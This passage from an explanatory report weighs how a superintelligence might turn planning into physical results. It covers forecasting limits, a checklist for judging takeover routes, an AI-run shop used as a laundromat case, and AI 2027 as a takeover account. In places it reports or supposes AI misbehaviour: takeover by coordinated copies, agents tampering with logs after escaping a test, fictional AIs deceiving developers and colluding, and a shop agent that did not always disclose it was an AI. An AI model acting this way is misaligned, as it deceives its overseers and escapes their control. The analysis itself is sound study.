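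Critics of the idea of superintelligence apply the same reasoning to human societies. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on limited energy, and it would be a coincidence if those constraints stopped us just where extra intelligence stops being useful. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories.

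Sotala's best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. The top participants, called superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the subjects, yet they predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did 100 days ahead.

The tournament measured accuracy by the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, with 0.5 for always answering 50%. After a year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. After two years the superforecasters scored 0.07. Someone who always gave an 81% chance to what actually happened would get about the same score, since

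2 × (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.07

Some of the improvement may have come from easier questions. Tetlock also found that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance when they look three to five years ahead. So the results show that people can do much better than ordinary forecasts on events up to about a year away, but not that anyone, human or machine, could foresee the politics of the next decade.

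Sotala thinks AI could make better predictions by considering more causes at once. People's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six steps. One expert used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, but did not foresee that the government would be cautious about closing unproductive factories. A computer model could include that caution along with thousands of other variables, and many copies of an AI could research different causes in parallel. But the superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors than other people, so extra variables may not explain their accuracy.

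AI companies have started to use large teams of agents for research. According to *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Anthropic announced in September that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. Some critics object to calling AI the discoverer, arguing that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools.

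Greater ability also seems to keep improving results within the human range. Sotala cites a long-running American study of exceptionally talented young people. In the least able quarter of those in the top 1%, 3.8% later earned patents, compared with 7.5% in the most able quarter and 19% in a group selected for ability found in one in 10,000 people. This counts against Barak and Edelman's suggestion that raw ability matters little beyond a certain point, though they were writing about leadership, and invention is closer to engineering.

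Sotala agrees with readers that fictional masterminds who plan for every contingency are unrealistic, and expects a superintelligence to keep revising its plans, as an expert player does. A superintelligence could also choose plans that depend less on prediction, just as a farmer who cannot forecast next month's weather can build a greenhouse.

### Other people and other AIs respond

Lee expects many AIs to compete in an economy not very different from today's, rather than one AI to take over the world. Much of the knowledge an AI would need is scattered among the staff and private databases of thousands of organisations, and some of it workers could not put into words. If a stranger started asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would probably become suspicious and tell them to stop answering.

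People already respond to AI systems in ways the systems' owners did not intend. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes an earlier AI agent that ran a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom and was soon manipulated.

One of Lee's readers objected that an AI takeover could happen despite competition. Millions of copies of one AI could divide up the work and pursue a shared goal while other companies kept using AIs they controlled. Competing AIs protect people only if they notice the danger and act on people's behalf. An economy in which most companies rent the same few models is also less diverse than it looks.

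Lee also argued that an AI would be bad at persuasion because it has no friends and cannot meet anyone face to face. That argument looks weaker now that AI has out-persuaded expert humans by text, at least on matters of opinion.

Amodei's point about laws and habits applies mainly to an AI that respects them. A rogue AI would not wait for a regulator to approve a clinical trial, but it would still need a hospital and doctors willing to work without approval.

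### A checklist for describing a route

These limits suggest what a lay audience needs to hear about any route from software to a physical result. The checklist below is this report's own synthesis, not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether it helps people understand AI.

1. **The steps.** What happens, in what order, and who or what carries out each step?
2. **What must already exist.** Which machines, materials, accounts, permissions and designs does the route depend on?
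3. **Time and cost.** How long would each step take, how much of that is waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten, and who pays?
4. **Who could notice or refuse.** Which people or other AIs would see the step happen, and could they stop it?
5. **The evidence.** Has each step been shown in use, shown in a test, or only argued?

"Shown in use" means that AI has done the step as part of ordinary work. "Shown in a test" means that AI has done it in an experiment, which may have been easier than real life. "Only argued" means that someone has given reasons to expect it. Joining the steps together needs its own evidence, because an AI that can do each of six steps separately may still fail to do all six in order.

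A gap in the checklist doesn't prove that a route is impossible, and a superintelligence might choose a route nobody has listed. But a speaker who names a particular route, such as ordering parts from a factory, makes a claim that people can check.

### Opening a laundromat

Suppose somebody asks an AI agent to open and run a laundromat. Y Combinator's directory entry for *RentAHuman*, a company it has invested in, mentions an experiment with an "AI-managed laundromat" but gives no results. The closest well-documented case is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 with an AI agent called Luna in charge.

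| Step | What must already exist | Who could notice or refuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent premises | A suitable empty shop and a company that can sign a lease | Landlord | Only argued |
| Install the machines | Washers, dryers, water, drains and power | Plumbers, electricians, inspectors | Only argued |
| Hire an attendant | Applicants and money for wages | Applicants | Shown in a test |
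| Buy supplies and set prices | Suppliers and a means of payment | Suppliers, staff | Shown in a test, with mistakes |
| Deal with a breakdown | Spare parts and a repairer | Repairer, customers | Paying a helper: shown in use. The whole job: only argued |
| Make a profit | Enough customers nearby | Customers, rival laundromats | Only argued |

The first step counts as only argued because Andon Market's owners gave Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna did advertise jobs, interview applicants and hire staff. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent at a café run on the same principle also read CVs and interviewed applicants by phone. Andon Market has real customers and employees, but its founders describe it as an experiment, so "shown in a test" is the safer label.

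The agents made poor purchases. Luna placed large unnecessary orders, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with far too many candles and no price tags. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) reports that another of the company's agents ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. A laundromat might suit an AI better because it sells fewer kinds of things than a café, but an agent that doesn't know what equipment is in the building could easily order the wrong parts for a dryer.

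Faster thinking would help with comparing suppliers and filling in forms, but it would not make the landlord reply, the dryers arrive or the inspector visit any sooner.

Andon Market's rent gives some idea of the cost. Good Morning America puts it at about $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the three years of the lease, which is well over twice Luna's starting budget. Suppose the laundromat pays the same rent and another $4,500 a month for wages, insurance and repairs, and earns $6 from each load after paying for water and power. To cover its monthly costs it would need

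(7,500 + 4,500) / 6 = 2,000 loads

or about 66 a day, before it recovered anything it had spent on the machines. Everything except the rent is an invented figure. But no amount of planning can produce 66 loads a day if the neighbours have washing machines at home. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the shop's founders thought unlikely.

The landlord, the plumber and the inspector can refuse, and most of them will want to know who is responsible if the place floods. Applicants can also turn down the job, but only those who know their employer is an AI can refuse for that reason. According to Andon Labs, Luna said it was an AI when asked directly but did not always mention it at the start.

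### Three familiar accounts on the same list

The table applies the checklist to the chess comparison, the first *Terminator* film and the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, treating each as an account of how an AI could defeat humanity.

| | Playing Stockfish | *The Terminator* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps | Empty | Filled: nuclear war, robot factories, then a hunt for survivors | Filled: research, trust, a robot economy, then a takeover |
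| What must already exist | Empty: the pieces are already on the board | Partly filled: missiles, but little about who supplies the factories | Mostly filled: chips, data centres, government support |
| Time and cost | Empty | Mostly empty: a few dates and no costs | Mostly filled: dates, computing power and company revenue |
| Who could notice or refuse | Empty: the opponent sees every move and nobody else is involved | Filled: Skynet's operators and the human resistance | Filled: staff, an oversight committee and rival governments |
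| The evidence | Empty outside chess | Empty | Partly filled: stronger for the early steps than the later ones |

An account can include every step and still be wrong, as in *The Terminator*, where one of the steps is time travel. A missing step matters less if the speaker isn't trying to describe a route. For example, someone who mentions Stockfish only to convey how it feels to face a much better player doesn't need to explain where the pieces came from.

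*AI 2027* leaves the fewest gaps, and a speaker could fill in much of the last row by labelling the story's events. AI has been shown to speed up AI research in practice. Agents have tampered with logs after escaping a test, but no AI is known to have deceived its developers for years, as the one in the story does. The secret bargain between an American and a Chinese AI is supported only by argument.
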